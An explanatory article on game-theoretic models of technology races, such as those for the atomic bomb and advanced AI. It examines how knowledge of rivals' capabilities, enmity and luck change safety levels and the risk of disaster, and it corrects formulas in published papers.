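# Information about rivals' progress in technology races

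## What competitors can know about each other, and why it affects safety

In a technology race, firms or states compete to be first to build something that would give its owner a large advantage over the others. Some of these technologies are dangerous, and not only to the people who build them. Safety work takes time and money, so each competitor has to decide how much speed to give up for it, and that decision depends partly on what it believes about its rivals. A firm has more reason to skip safety tests if it thinks a rival is about to finish than if it thinks it is years ahead.

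The usual historical example is the atomic bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme), feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations. The team showed that this was very unlikely and went ahead, though some members were still worried. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the decision to move quickly partly to American uncertainty about how far Germany had got. Germany never built a bomb, and Albert Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing for the American one if he had known that Germany would not succeed.

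AI developers' safety policies now also depend on what rivals are doing. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capability far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect that July, makes two promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that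 every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, it will match their precautions or delay until it can make the argument too. Both promises depend on evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after rigorously confirming that the risks had really changed.

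### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a small model that much of the later theory starts from. Each competitor has a capability, which is how strong it is in the race before it gives anything up for safety, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The competitor with the highest score wins and builds the technology, and its safety level is also the chance that the technology works. If the technology fails, the resulting disaster hurts the losers as much as the winner.

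Suppose two competitors have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1. If both choose complete safety, they score 0.4 and 0.1, and the stronger one wins with no risk to anybody. But the weaker one can win by cutting its safety level to 0.6, which raises its score to 0.5 and creates a 40% chance of disaster. The stronger one can respond by cutting its safety level to 0.8, which raises its score to 0.6, and the weaker one may then cut again. Economists call this a race to the bottom, because each cut is a sensible response to the one before, even though neither competitor wants a disaster.

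How far safety falls depends on three quantities. The first is enmity, written *e*, which is how much a competitor loses when a rival wins safely. If a competitor's own safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0, a competitor does not mind who wins and has no reason to cut corners. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is also the largest chance of disaster that a competitor would accept to be sure of beating a perfectly careful rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative was to lag behind. In the model, an enmity of only 0.1 is enough for a competitor to accept a 10% risk.

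In the model, each competitor's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to μ, the capability range. Safety levels run from 0 to 1, so a competitor that drops all precautions gains at most one point. When μ is 10, the average capability gap between two competitors is about 3.3 points, and cutting corners will rarely close it. When μ is 0.5, the average gap is about 0.17, so skipping precautions affects the outcome more than capability does.

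Armstrong and colleagues let the higher score win every time. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose competitors are two states, replace that rule with a probability and add a third quantity, decisiveness, written *m*, for how surely a small lead wins the race. If *k* is each side's score, the chance that competitor 1 beats competitor 2 is

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where the upright e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and has nothing to do with enmity. For a lead of 0.1 this gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 10, and over 99% when *m* is 50. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever anyone does. Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search a wide space of ideas for one that works.

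### Choosing well without knowing the rival

The predicted outcome in these models is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own choice. Such an outcome can be collectively irrational even though each party acts rationally, as Karl-Göran Mäler pointed out in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, which John Nash shared.

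An example with invented numbers shows how. Two laboratories, A and B, can each be careful or hasty. A careful winner's technology always works, and a hasty winner's works 70% of the time. Enmity is 1, so each laboratory cares only about its own safe win. Suppose they have made equal progress. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time, and if only one is hasty, it wins 90% of the time. When both are careful, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. If B is careful, A can raise its chance to 63% (90% of 70%) by being hasty. If B is hasty, A has a 10% chance if it stays careful and a 35% chance if it is hasty too. A therefore does better by being hasty whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up hasty, each with a 35% chance of a safe win instead of 50%.

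That reasoning requires A to know that B is level. John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 prize, worked out in the late 1960s how to extend equilibrium to players who lack such knowledge. Each player assigns probabilities to what it cannot see, then chooses what is best on average given those probabilities and how each possible kind of rival would act. Theorists call the result a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

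Suppose now that B may be either level with A or far behind, and that only B knows which. If B is far behind, A wins 95% of the time however either behaves. Haste then gains B nothing, and B is careful. If B is level it is hasty, as before. A's chances of a safe win are these:

| A's choice | B is level (and hasty) | B is far behind (and careful) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 95% |
| Hasty | 35% | 66.5% |

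A does better to be hasty if it thinks the chance that B is level is above about 53%, and careful otherwise.

If A learns the truth before it chooses, the effect on safety depends on what A believed beforehand, even when the technology and the laboratories are the same. If A had put the chance at 70%, it would have been hasty without the news, so learning the truth can only make it more careful. The overall probability of disaster then falls from about 30% to 21%. If A had put the chance at 40%, it would have been careful without the news, so learning the truth can only make it hastier, and the probability of disaster rises slightly, from about 11% to 12%.

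The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned five papers that later work on repeated games built on. According to the publisher's synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's, the papers addressed disarmament negotiations in which neither side knew the other's arsenal or weapons technology, so neither could tell what an agreement was worth to it.

### Ignorance of a rival, ignorance of oneself, and luck

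Race models usually compare three cases. With public information, everyone knows every competitor's capability. With private information, each competitor knows only its own. With no information, nobody knows any capability, including their own. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the 2013 solution uses the ordinary Nash equilibrium for the public and no-information cases, and needs the Bayesian Nash equilibrium only for private information, where competitors know different things.

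Armstrong and colleagues defended the idea that a firm may not know its own strength by pointing to the AI research of their day. Organisations knew what money, staff and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work, so they could not tell how much their resources would help them in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more doubtful and treat this case as a lower bound, since a real state probably has at least some understanding of how to build what it is racing for. That seems right for any competitor with working prototypes, and it makes private information the more realistic assumption for a secretive race.

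Even when competitors know each other's strength exactly, luck still makes the outcome of a race uncertain. In a summary of their model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give an example from nuclear physics. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons, a step towards a working reactor. Soviet scientists, who were behind in the race, had already made the discovery but failed to apply it. An accurate ranking of the two programmes would not have predicted that. Decisiveness captures this kind of uncertainty in the model.

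Low decisiveness and ignorance of one's own capability are easier to tell apart in formal models than in historical cases. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this range as a sign of low decisiveness, because nobody could say how much an extra unit of effort would achieve. It could equally be a sign that competitors didn't know their own capability.

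### Five things to know about a rival

In the basic models, competitors can be ignorant only of capability, and everything else, including how much the others hate to lose, is common knowledge. Real competitors are uncertain about much more. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and mention unequal enmities and uncertain safety levels as possible refinements.

Competitors may not know a rival's pace. A rival that is behind but moving fast can be more worrying than one that is ahead but has stalled. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state watches a weaker one trying to acquire a weapon. In the model, the estimated time to completion predicts a preventive attack better than the existence of a programme does. Pace is also harder to observe than capability, because measuring it takes at least two observations and a rival can speed up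 or slow down between them.

Exposing a team's unsafe practices can lead others to punish it, while exposing its capability carries no such penalty. In the race model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams choose in each round whether to follow safety precautions. A team that ignores them moves faster, but others may find out, and then nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. The more likely exposure is, the less a team gains by ignoring precautions.

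A competitor can also learn about dangers that a rival has discovered. Teller's worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere applied to any country that set one off, including Germany. Such a disaster would hurt everyone, so a competitor that keeps a danger secret is still at risk from rivals who don't know about it. However, a warning may also reveal how far the sender has progressed.

A rival's intentions are the hardest to observe. They include how badly it wants to win, what it would do with the technology, and whether it would slow down if others did. Anthropic has announced intentions in its conditional promises, and a competitor has to judge whether to believe them. Researchers who study arms races have examined how such judgements go wrong. In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states tend to be too pessimistic about why a rival is arming.

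### How the knowledge travels

Scientists reveal much about their progress by publishing. American, Soviet and German physicists published major results on nuclear fission in open journals at the start of the Second World War, and American scientists began to withhold theirs only around 1940, when a bomb started to look achievable. A product release or a public test reveals more and is hard to fake. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower promptly made speed a priority, which he had not done before.

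Rumours and boasts take little effort, so they are unreliable. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that same month that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but four years later the country had only four intercontinental missiles. Spies can check such claims, and firms can use milder methods, such as reverse-engineering a rival's products and hiring away its employees (Bostrom, 2011, *Information Hazards*).

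Inspection requires the consent of the inspected party, but a refusal also gives rivals information. When South Africa refused to let international inspectors into its reactors in the 1970s, the United States grew suspicious and stopped selling it nuclear fuel. Even so, the outside world did not realise how far South Africa had got when it assembled its first bomb in 1979. Bostrom describes a related effect, in which someone who discovers an attempt to hide an idea concludes that it must be valuable and looks into it harder.

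According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, racing itself is likely to promote secrecy. If so, these channels will become less open as a race goes on, and competitors will have to rely more on rumour, espionage and guesswork just when their decisions about safety matter most.

### When true information does harm

The obvious remedy is to tell everyone the truth, but spreading true information can also cause harm. Bostrom calls this risk an information hazard. Khrushchev's boast was false, so it was not an information hazard, whatever damage it did. Many of Bostrom's examples involve information that makes someone more able to do harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Another example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Even demonstrating that a bomb is possible makes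 it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one.

Knowledge of a rival's capability can be hazardous even when it teaches no one how to build anything. When laboratory A in the example above found out that B was level with it, it learned no new technique, only that it would benefit from rushing. Armstrong and colleagues found that competitors who know more about capabilities can run a greater risk of disaster, and they called this a special case of an information hazard.

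Bostrom catalogued such harms but expressly did not weigh them against the benefits of information. In races, the difficulty lies in weighing the two, because the same fact may alarm one competitor and reassure another, and secrecy has already led states to race against rivals who were not racing. When does better information about a rival make a competitor more careful, and when does it make the competitor less careful?

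## The finding that knowing capabilities can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues studied this question by solving the same race three times, changing only what the teams know. Their paper came out as a technical report in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. The rules are those of the basic race, with any number of teams, *n*, whose capabilities are independent. All the teams choose their safety levels at the same time, the team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster.

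"Racing to the Precipice" concludes that knowledge of capabilities makes a disaster more likely. Its formulas support this for a team's knowledge of its own capability, but knowledge of rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk.

### Solving the race

A team that does not know its rivals' capabilities must weigh two effects of slightly cutting its safety level, *s*. The cut raises its chance of winning. Beating an equally careful rival rather than losing is worth *se*, because the team's average payoff is *s* if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if the rival wins. But the cut also makes the technology more likely to fail in races the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal.

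Suppose nobody knows any capability, including their own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. A cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, which is worth ε*se*/μ. It costs ε/*n*, which is the size of the cut times the chance that the team would have won without it. The two are equal when

*s* = μ/(*en*).

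When this exceeds 1, teams take full precautions, and the same cap applies to the other solutions. Two teams with an enmity of 1 take full precautions once μ reaches 2.

A team that knows its own capability, *x*, can adjust its safety level to its chances. In equilibrium a more capable team always has the higher score, so a team wins only if every rival is weaker, which has probability (*x*/μ)^(*n*−1). A weak team will rarely win, so it has little to lose by cutting safety, while a strong team has a lot to lose. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

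*se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′),

where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. That rate matters because it determines how closely the rivals' scores bunch together, and therefore how many of them a small cut would overtake. The solution is

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).

With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team of capability 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and any team of capability 2 or more takes full precautions.

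When everyone knows every capability, the only thing that matters is the leader's lead over the second team, written Δ. If the leader chooses *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. Doing so would give the second team a payoff of just under *s* − Δ, whereas letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when

*s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader takes as much care as it can without letting the second team overtake it, since it is already winning and taking less care would only add risk.

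The two competitors in the earlier example, with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, have a gap of 0.3. If their enmity is 0.5, they stop cutting safety when the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the second team's is 0.3. The second team's level matches the formula Emery-Xu and colleagues give for it, (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. Both teams then score 0.8, the leader barely wins, and the chance of disaster is 40%. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3, and the second team takes no precautions and still loses. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

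### Comparing the risks

The overall risk is an average over all the capabilities that the teams might have drawn. For two teams the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and capability range | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 3 | 0 | 4/27 (15%) | 8/27 (30%) |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 3 | 0 | 8% | 16% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
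| *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Total ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and the formulas show that it is never more dangerous than the others, whatever the values of *e* and μ. Private information is safer than public information in the top two rows, equally dangerous in the third, and more dangerous in the last.

The top row shows why public knowledge can be dangerous. With private information, a team cuts corners only if its capability is below 2. The stronger team wins, so there is a risk only if both teams are below 2. This happens in 4 races out of 9, and the chance of disaster in those races averages about 33%. With public information, there is a risk whenever the gap in capability is less than 1, however strong the teams are. This happens in 5 races out of 9, and the chance of disaster in those races averages 53%. Two very capable teams would be careful if neither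 knew the other's capability, but they cut corners if they know they are nearly level.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that this difference grows with μ. The chance that any one team is weak falls as 1/μ, so the chance that all *n* teams are weak falls as 1/μ^*n*, but the chance that the second team is close behind the leader falls only as 1/μ. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 10, the risk is 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information.

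Extra competitors widen the difference. With five teams instead of two in that race, the private-information risk falls to 0.5%, because it is less likely that all five are weak. The public-information risk rises to 22%, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. Extra teams lower the private-information risk only when the capability range, μ, is large. When μ is small, they increase the risk in all three cases.

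### When public knowledge is safer

The bottom row of the table describes a race in which skipping precautions matters more than capability and a rival's victory is only half as bad as a disaster. With private information, even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 0.5, chooses a safety level of only 0.33. It cannot be more careful because weaker teams, which rarely win and so have little to lose, skip precautions and might overtake it. With public information, a leader at 0.5 that can see its rival at 0.1 has a lead of 0.4 and can raise its safety level to 0.8. If the rival is at 0.45 instead, the leader's safety level drops to 0.1, lower than with private information. Averaged over all possible races, though, the winner's safety level is 0.33 with public information and 0.22 with private information.

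This is not a rare exception. For any number of teams and any enmity below 1, the formulas make public information safer than private information whenever μ is no larger than *e*, and often well beyond that. With two teams, public information remains the safer case until μ reaches about 1.44 at an enmity of 0.9, 1.67 at an enmity of 0.5 and 4.07 at an enmity of 0.1. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print a formula for this crossover that contains (*e* + 1)³ where the 2013 results imply (*e* + 1)². Theirs would put the crossover at 2.42 for an enmity of 0.5, but public information is already the more dangerous case at μ = 2, by 23% to 19%.)

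The difference is very large when enmity is very low. If *e* is 0.01 and μ is 0.5, the risk is 2% with public information and 67% with private information. Teams that barely mind losing seem unlikely to behave so recklessly. The result arises because the weakest possible team has no chance of winning, so it gives up nothing by dropping its precautions. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut their own precautions to stay ahead of it, and so on up the range.

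In the abstract, Armstrong and colleagues write that the more teams know about each other's capabilities, "the more the danger increases", which is a stronger claim than their results support. They acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer when μ and *e* are both low, and their charts for an enmity of 0.5 show this. They kept the statement in the 2016 version, adding only that the results might not persist in more realistic models. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes the finding more accurately, as the possibility that more knowledge can raise the overall risk.

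### Which premises the result depends on

Public knowledge of capabilities is dangerous mainly because the highest score always wins. Suppose two teams know that they are equally capable, both have chosen a safety level of 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. Each has an expected payoff of 0.6. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.79, it wins for certain, and its payoff jumps to 0.79. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, compares this jump to a cliff. Even a tiny cut greatly increases the chance of winning, so a team that knows where the jump occurs will always make the cut.

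The post gives a rule for when a team should move resources from safety to speed if there is no cliff. The team divides the proportional fall in its chance of building the technology safely by the proportional rise in its chance of winning. It should make the move only if the result is less than the share of value it would lose if its rival won. Suppose the cut in safety from 0.8 to 0.79 raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 51%. Safety would fall by 1.25% and the chance of winning would rise by 2%, a ratio of 0.625. The team would lose half the value if its rival won, so the cut is not worth making, because 0.625 is more than 0.5.

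Not knowing a rival's capability also smooths out the sudden jump in a team's chance of winning, according to the post, because the team cannot tell how small a cut in safety would be enough. That explains much of the protection that ignorance gives in the 2013 model. If luck already makes the outcome uncertain, ignorance adds less protection, and the race can be safer when capabilities are public.

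In *Information in risky technology races*, a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call certain victory one of two unrealistic assumptions behind the 2013 results. They add that leading AI laboratories regularly publish capability results and still invest significantly in safety, contrary to the model's prediction. This is weak evidence against the model, because it also predicts a good deal of safety when enmity is low or the capability range is large, and nobody has measured either for AI laboratories.

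Emery-Xu and colleagues also challenge the assumption that only the winner's safety matters, since a losing team may run dangerous tests before the race is over. When they let the loser's safety level affect the outcome too, the risk rose in all three information cases, because each side got only part of the benefit of its own care. The increase may be especially large in the public case. At an enmity of 1, the second team in the 2013 model drops every precaution, which is harmless only because that team never builds anything.

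The teams also choose once, and all at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues solve only for the point where the race to the bottom ends. The economists Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that the model is static, so questions of observing and coordinating with a rival over time do not arise. In a single round, a team can use information about a rival only to work out whether cutting corners is worthwhile. Over many rounds, it could also use the information to slow down when the rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time and found that restraint is harder to sustain when each firm's latest capabilities are hidden. The 2013 ranking of public and private information therefore cannot be applied to races in which competitors keep watching and responding to each other.

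A reader of *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, used the same premise to question the finding about a team's knowledge of its own capabilities. The reader argued that a laboratory's investment in safety can change radically over time, and may increase a lot if its leaders come to believe that their work is close to being dangerous. In the model, a team that learns it is strong does become more careful, but it learns only its position in the race, not how dangerous the technology is. The model therefore leaves out this benefit of self-knowledge, though the objection doesn't show that the benefit is large enough to reverse the finding.

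In the model, capability is fixed before the race starts, so a team that discovers it is behind cannot spend more, copy its rival or hire better people. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same assumption, arguing that races for new technologies are usually too short for states to increase their military budgets much. Their main example fits this poorly, because American officials drastically increased funding as they became confident that an atomic bomb was possible. By 1944 the Manhattan Project had cost 0.4% of US GDP.

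The assumption matters even more if information about a rival includes the rival's methods. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that choose how much computing power to put into making AI more capable. In an illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the 69-month pace without a rule, because none could get ahead of the others and each would bear all the danger that its research added.

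In the 2013 model, making all the teams equally capable would have the opposite effect. With no lead, the winner's safety level would be zero and disaster would be certain. The models differ because Armstrong and colleagues let a team with no advantage in capability pull ahead by dropping its precautions, while in Gan's ideal case any advance reaches everyone immediately. Gan accepts that in practice publication is delayed and laboratories keep some research private. Still, the 2013 result is about knowing how strong a rival is, and it does not show that sharing research is dangerous.

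Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the teams' capabilities are independent, and the case for private information relies on this. The factor 1/μ^*n* comes from multiplying together each team's chance of being weak. If all the teams depend on the same published science and it turns out to be inadequate, they will probably all be weak. Having five teams would then give much less protection than the formula implies.

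Finally, every unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Some such trade-off is still standard in newer work. For example, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed. If precautions didn't slow teams down, every team would take them in full, and what anyone knew about capabilities would make no difference. Another participant in the *AI arms race* discussion suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety to make a system work properly, in which case skipping them would gain less speed.

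Halving the speed that a team gains by cutting corners on safety has the same effect in the model as doubling μ, the capability range. This lowers the risk in all three cases, but it also makes public information more likely to be riskier than private information, which is the hazard that Armstrong and colleagues found. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling μ from 1.5 to 3 reduces the risk from 33% to 8% with private information and from 30% to 16% with public information.

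### Secrecy and trust

Armstrong and colleagues drew only modest advice from their result. They thought outsiders would have limited influence over what teams know, but could use any they had to encourage teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They warned in a footnote, however, that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, was more tentative about capabilities than the 2013 abstract had been. He judged openness about safety measures and goals to be plausibly beneficial, and listed openness about capability as only "possibly" one of the kinds that could tighten a race.

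The model doesn't include trust directly, but a loss of trust would probably raise enmity. In the table, replacing public information with private information lowers the risk from 16% to 8% when the capability range is 3 and enmity is 0.5. If the secrecy also made the teams suspicious enough to raise their enmity to 1, the risk would be 15%, almost as high as with public information.

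## When luck matters, public knowledge can be safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of the rules of the 2013 model but added luck, using the logistic formula in which decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. They concluded that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when a race is highly decisive, but safer when luck plays a larger part.

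This conclusion is partly right, because luck removes much of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in public information. But luck also makes races with private information safer, and the published solution understates this effect because of an error. With the error corrected, private information is still safer than public information in the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to show the reversal.

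### What luck does to a cut in safety

Take a state with safety level *s* that has a chance *p* of beating a rival with safety level *r*. If it cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about *mp*(1 − *p*)ε. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*r* to it. The cut costs it ε*p*, because the technology is now more likely to fail in the races it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when

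*s* − (1 − *e*)*r* = 1/(*m*(1 − *p*)).

When capabilities are public, both states satisfy this condition in equilibrium, unless one of them already takes full precautions. If they are equally capable, each wins half the time and both choose

*s* = 2/(*em*).

At an enmity of 0.9, two evenly matched states choose a safety level of 0.04 when *m* is 50, 0.22 when *m* is 10 and 0.56 when *m* is 4. They take full precautions once *m* falls to about 2.2. In the 2013 model they would take none, because the smallest cut in safety would be certain to win the race. That is also why the earlier example, in which two teams both choose 0.8 at an enmity of 0.5, was unstable. When *m* is 5, neither team gains by moving away from 0.8.

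The formula also shows that enmity and decisiveness multiply each other, so for two states that are level, doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. This helps explain why, in the simulations of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a very decisive race becomes extremely dangerous even at low enmity.

### The three cases

When no state knows any capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both choose

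*s* = μ/(2*e*[*F*(μ) − *F*(0)]),

where *F*(*c*) is the chance that a rival's capability plus its luck comes to less than *c*. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears. The rival's total must then lie between 0 and μ, so the bracket equals 1 and the safety level becomes μ/(2*e*), as in the 2013 model with two teams.

For private information they give a safety level that depends on a state's own capability, *x*:

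*s* = ∫*F*(*c*)^*e* d*c* / *F*(*x*)^*e*,

with the integral running over all values of *c* up to *x*. Without luck, *F*(*c*) is simply *c*/μ, and the formula reduces to *x*/(*e* + 1), which is again the 2013 answer. With public information there is no simple formula for an ordinary value of *m*, so they solve the two states' conditions together by computer. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability. As before, no safety level can exceed 1.

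All three solutions therefore reduce to those of Armstrong and colleagues when luck disappears. At the other extreme, when *m* is close to 0, cutting corners gains a state almost nothing, so every state takes full precautions. In between, risk generally rises with *m*. For public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that risk is higher when *m* is unlimited than when it is near 0, and in their simulations risk falls slightly once *m* passes 20.

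### Far apart and close together

When information about progress is public, states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, but states that discover they are close cut their safety levels to get ahead.

Suppose that enmity is 0.9, *m* is 4 and μ is 1.44, and that a state has a capability of 0.72, in the middle of the range. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of about 0.68. If it learns that its rival has a capability of 0, it raises its safety level to 0.93, and the chance of disaster falls from about 36% to 21%. If it learns that its rival is also at 0.72, both states lower their safety levels to 0.56, and the chance of disaster rises from about 32% to 44%. The change is larger for strong states. Two states with capabilities of 1.2 run a risk of about 3% when neither knows the other's capability, and 44% when both do.

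Only the leader becomes more careful when the gap is wide. In this example, the lagging state's safety level falls from 0.56 when the two are level to 0.36 when it is 1.44 points behind. The race is still safer because the leader takes full precautions and wins 96% of the time. Anything that gave the laggard a better chance of winning would make the wide gap more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a race unfolds over time and a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

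As *m* falls, close races quickly become less dangerous. A small cut in safety is most likely to change the winner when the race is close, so that is also where luck most reduces the incentive to cut. Two evenly matched states take almost no precautions at *m* = 50 but full precautions at *m* = 2.2. Races with wide gaps change much less, because a leader more than about one point ahead takes full precautions at any *m*. Public information therefore keeps most of its benefit while doing less harm.

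Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that as *m* falls, safety improves more slowly when information is private. A state that cannot see its rival's progress never learns that the race is close, so a fall in *m* should change its behaviour less. On this reasoning, public information must eventually become safer than private information.

### The reversal at *m* = 6

Their main chart uses the same values, a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. It shows public information as safer than private information when *m* is below about 6, and as riskier above that. An earlier draft gives figures on either side. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, report average safety levels that imply a 36% risk with private information and 31% with public information at *m* = 4. At *m* = 7 the risks are 45% and 47%. (The draft prints an enmity of 0.2 beside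 these figures. That must be a slip for 0.9, because at 0.2 both states would take full precautions at *m* = 4 and public information would carry no risk.)

The figures for public information are correct, but those for private information are too high. The private-information formula gives the wrong result as the capability range shrinks towards zero. In that limit, the two states are equally capable and both know it, so all three information cases should give the same safety level. The formulas for no information and public information both give 2/(*em*), which is 2/*m* at an enmity of 1, but the private-information formula gives only 1.39/*m*.

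The mistake comes from treating the rival as if it knew its luck in advance. The proof in the 2022 draft adds luck to the rival's capability and then has the rival choose a safety level based on the total, but in the model as described, a state sees its capability and not its luck. The published article prints the same formula.

The correct solution applies the condition for a worthwhile cut to each state, averaged over all the capabilities its rival might have. Solving this numerically gives the following approximate risks for the charted example:

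| Decisiveness | No information | Private, as published | Private, corrected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 4 | 0 | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| *m* = 7 | 7% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

Private information is now safer at 4 and 7, by 8 or 9 percentage points, and the ranking does not change at 6. Public information becomes much safer as luck increases, as Emery-Xu and colleagues said, but the safety of private information increases even more.

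Public knowledge becomes safer because luck changes how the weakest state behaves. Without luck, the weakest state cannot win, so it drops all its precautions, and stronger states cut theirs in response. With luck, it has some chance of winning and wants its technology to work if it wins. Its safety level rises from 0 at unlimited *m* to about 0.23 at *m* = 7 and 0.41 at *m* = 4. Stronger states also become more careful because their weakest rival is less reckless.

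Luck can remove public information's safety advantage. When enmity and μ are both 0.5, the 2013 formulas, which don't include luck, give a risk of 67% with public information and 78% with private information. With luck at *m* = 7, the risks are about 36% with public information and 34% with private information. In this example public knowledge is clearly safer in the race without luck, which is the opposite of the pattern Emery-Xu and colleagues describe.

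Their finding that having no information is never riskier than having private information holds in all of these examples, though the published proof relies on the faulty formula. In the 2022 draft, Emery and colleagues also say that having no information is never riskier than having public information, but they support this with charts for a selection of extreme values, not a full proof. Neither finding is much use as advice, because states would have to be ignorant of their own strength to follow it.

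### The condition for a race without luck

Separately, the condition that Emery-Xu and colleagues print for public information being riskier at unlimited *m* has a cube where there should be a square. The 2013 formulas show why. For two teams, and a capability range of at least *e* + 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues simplify to these risks:

Private information: (*e* + 1)²/(3μ²)

Public information: *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²)

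Multiplying both by 3μ² shows that public information is riskier when 3*e*μ − *e*² is greater than (*e* + 1)², or

μ > ((*e* + 1)² + *e*²)/(3*e*).

The cube appears in the 2022 draft, in a manuscript from August 2023 and in the journal article.

The corrected condition gives the exact crossover only when enmity is about 0.62 or less. Above that, the crossover is at a capability range smaller than *e* + 1, where the private-information risk follows a different formula, 1 − 2μ/(3(*e* + 1)). With that formula, the crossover at an enmity of 0.9 is about 1.44, which is the capability range in the main chart. Public and private information are therefore equally risky in that example when luck disappears, and Emery-Xu and colleagues label them as equal there in their August 2023 manuscript. The cubed condition would put the crossover at 2.84 and make public information clearly safer, which contradicts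 their chart. The error seems confined to the printed condition, since the chart has the right limit.

### How decisive is a race to build AI?

In the charted example, decisiveness affects the risk more than information does. When capabilities are public, lowering *m* from 7 to 4 reduces the risk from 47% to 31%. Hiding capabilities at *m* = 7 would reduce it only to 38%.

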